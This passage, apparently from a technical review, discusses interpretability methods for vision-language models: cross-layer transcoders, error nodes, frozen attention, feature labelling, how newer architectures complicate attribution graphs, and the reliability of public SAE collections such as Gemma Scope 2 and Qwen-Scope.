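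To save time, they built each multi-layer dictionary from features in existing single-layer dictionaries, but this brought in several copies of the same concept. To limit the duplicates, they went through the layers in order and, for each feature they selected, excluded the most similar features in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. The same measure could help group duplicates in Yang and colleagues' graphs without training a CLT, although a high dot product can also mean that one feature activates a different one.

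On text, CLTs do produce more compact graphs. In an example from McDougall and colleagues, a CLT needed fewer features than per-layer transcoders to account for the same share of influence. Adding a direct linear map from each MLP block's input to its output improved both types, because the features no longer had to represent the linear part of the computation. For Gemma 3 4B, such a map is a good improvement to try first because it has only 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with 839 million in one of Yang and colleagues' transcoders.

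### Errors and frozen attention

CLTs still leave errors. The CLTs in CLT-Forge explain about 70% to 80% of the variance (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.3) and have a replacement score of about 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the influence in their graphs starts from error nodes, even on text and in small models. Draye and colleagues tried training directly for a higher replacement score, but the results were unstable.

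Each position and layer has its own error node, so one picture adds 8,704 of them in Gemma. Yang and colleagues report the FVU of their transcoders but no replacement score for their graphs, so it is unclear how much of the path from picture to answer the graphs explain.

Frozen attention is a more serious gap. Attributing each attention weight to pairs of features would close it, but would take a great deal of computation. At layer 20 of Gemma, up to 960 features from earlier layers can contribute to the state of a text token, and up to 960 to the state of an image token. That makes about 920,000 pairs for one attention weight. With 8 heads and 256 image tokens, a single text position at this layer has almost 1.9 billion pairs. Most of them are probably negligible, but researchers need a way to find the others without computing them all.

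For now, combining methods is more practical. Attention knockouts and activation patching can locate the transfer of image information, and the compute they need doesn't depend on the size of a dictionary. Researchers could then explain only the attention heads that matter for that transfer.

### Labelling by hand

If labelling a feature by hand took one minute, one person would need 33 hours to label a graph with 2,000 features, and over 40 years of full-time work to label all 5.6 million features in the transcoders of Yang and colleagues. One minute is an assumption, and probably too short for an unclear visual feature. Zhao and colleagues call manual annotation infeasible for multimodal models.

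Language models can label text features more cheaply. McDougall and colleagues gave a model some passages that activate a feature and others that don't, and asked it to explain the feature. To test the explanation, they had the model use it to pick out the activating passages from a new, shuffled list. Features that are active more often were slightly harder to explain.

The same test would work for pictures if a VLM wrote the explanations. It would be especially useful for features labelled from a few similar photographs. Yang and colleagues consider current automatic methods too expensive for their features, but the cost would be manageable for the few dozen features that support a paper's main claims.

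### Newer model designs

Gemma 3 4B is convenient to study because every image becomes 256 tokens that enter the language model once. Many newer models differ in ways that affect these methods.

**Variable resolution.** *MOSS-VL Technical Report* describes an encoder that accepts pictures of 4,096 to 16.8 million pixels. Each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture can produce from 4 to about 16,400 tokens. If a model of Gemma's size placed all of these tokens in its sequence, a picture of the largest size could have 27 million active features at its image positions, and its saved activations would take up 5.7 GB.

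Variable resolution also makes pictures harder to compare. Position 137 in Gemma's grid always covers the same part of the picture, but with variable resolution its location depends on the picture's dimensions. *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* avoids this by resizing every picture to 336 by 336 pixels before giving it to Qwen3-VL-8B, and reports a 24 by 24 grid of patches. That grid fits patches of 14 pixels, but MOSS-VL's encoder, which was taken from Qwen3-VL, uses patches of 16 pixels, which would give a 21 by 21 grid. If the reported grid is wrong, any map of features back to the picture that relies on it is also wrong. Resizing also removes the small details that high resolution is meant to preserve.

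Some newer models, including Qwen3-VL, add more features from the vision encoder to the image tokens in several early layers of the language model. An attribution graph for such a model needs extra source nodes at each of these layers. Without them, the incoming edges of later features don't account for their full input, and the graph attributes too little to the image. When researchers patch the image tokens before layer 1, they also have to replace the features added in later layers, which can still carry information from the original image. A sudden change in how closely image tokens resemble text could also come from the added features rather than from the language model's own processing.

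MOSS-VL brings in images through 12 inserted cross-attention layers and keeps visual tokens out of the text sequence. Features are therefore active only at text positions, which removes most of the overhead of image tokens. However, the cross-attention layers have their own feed-forward blocks, which also need transcoders.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. This makes little difference to an SAE on the residual stream, which only receives the combined result. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for two such models, with 30 and 35 billion parameters. Some of these SAEs have 64 features per dimension to capture finer distinctions.

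A transcoder has a harder task, because a small change in its input can switch the token to a different expert. Researchers could train one transcoder for all experts together or one for each expert, which would multiply the compute needed. They could also hold the routing fixed, as they do with attention, but the graph wouldn't show why image tokens go to particular experts. Qwen-Scope contains no transcoders, so it doesn't show which of these options works.

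**Replacements for attention.** The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, combines a mixture of experts with Gated Delta Networks, according to Qwen. A Gated Delta layer updates a fixed-size memory token by token, rather than comparing every token with every earlier one. Researchers could probably still compute an attribution graph by holding the layer's gates fixed. Attention knockout becomes more complicated, because the layer has no single connection from a text token to an image token to block. Researchers would have to keep a second memory that excludes the image and have the blocked tokens read from it.

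### Which public dictionaries have seen images?

Gemma Scope 2 is the largest collection of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 family, covering every layer of all five model sizes, up to 27 billion parameters. Using it would save researchers from training their own, but McDougall and colleagues trained it only on text. For the instruction-tuned models, they continued training on text chats.

Researchers could still apply the collection to image tokens, as Venhoff and colleagues did with its predecessor. But the published evaluations use text, so researchers would first have to measure the FVU on image tokens at each layer. A high FVU would make a graph based on these transcoders unreliable.

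The model card for the 4B version, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, can mislead because it lists a folder with CLTs, although its introduction and the paper both restrict CLTs to the 270M and 1B models.

The Qwen-Scope report doesn't specify whether the "in-house pretraining data" used to train its SAEs included images, although Qwen describes Qwen3.5 itself as trained on images and text together. All the applications the report presents involve text. The SAE training also excluded activations with extremely large norms. If the data did include images, and the image tokens had norms as large as those Krojer and colleagues measured in VLMs built on Qwen2, this filter may have removed many of them.

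Yang and colleagues have published their code and their transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, which were trained on data that included images. Damianos and colleagues promise to release theirs once their paper is accepted. If different groups used the same set, they could label the same features and check one another's circuits.

The developers' public collections also leave out their largest models. Qwen-Scope covers models up to 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest Qwen3.5 model, and Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma but not Google's Gemini models. Draye and colleagues note that companies such as Anthropic don't release their frameworks for training CLTs, so outside researchers can't repeat that work on the companies' models.

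### Are the features reliable?

McDougall and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. The FVU doesn't measure how much an SAE's errors change the model's output, so they insert the SAE's reconstruction into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They list whether SAEs do better than simple alternatives on practical tasks as an open problem.

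Features can also vary between training runs. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs from different random starts, only the most used features were similar each time. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained from several random starts for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity, so researchers can test whether a feature in a circuit appears in more than one dictionary. Running this test on the VLM graphs would require training the transcoders again, which would take another 480 GPU-hours for the larger set.

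Qwen-Scope has some of the more convincing evidence that SAE features affect a model's behaviour. When a Qwen model switched to Chinese partway through an English answer, a feature for Chinese had usually become more active over the preceding tokens. Subtracting that feature's direction made these switches less frequent, while subtracting the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

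The Qwen team then trained models to keep such features inactive. In one setting, unwanted switches to Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of answers in the 1.7B model, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in the 8B model. The reductions for Russian and Korean were also smaller in the 8B model. This suggests that an intervention that works on a small model may work less well on a larger one, though two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

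Another of their experiments shows that a feature can pass a causal test and still have the wrong label. The team looked for features that cause endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Strengthening these features caused repetition and suppressing them reduced it. But the same features were also active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied the options of a multiple-choice question. They represent repetition in general, so suppressing them during training could have damaged useful behaviour.

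Visual features need the same check. If suppressing a feature labelled "six-fingered hand" changed a VLM's answer, this would show that the feature affects the answer, but it might respond to any hand. Researchers would have to test it on pictures of ordinary hands, gloves and other groups of six to find out whether the label is right.
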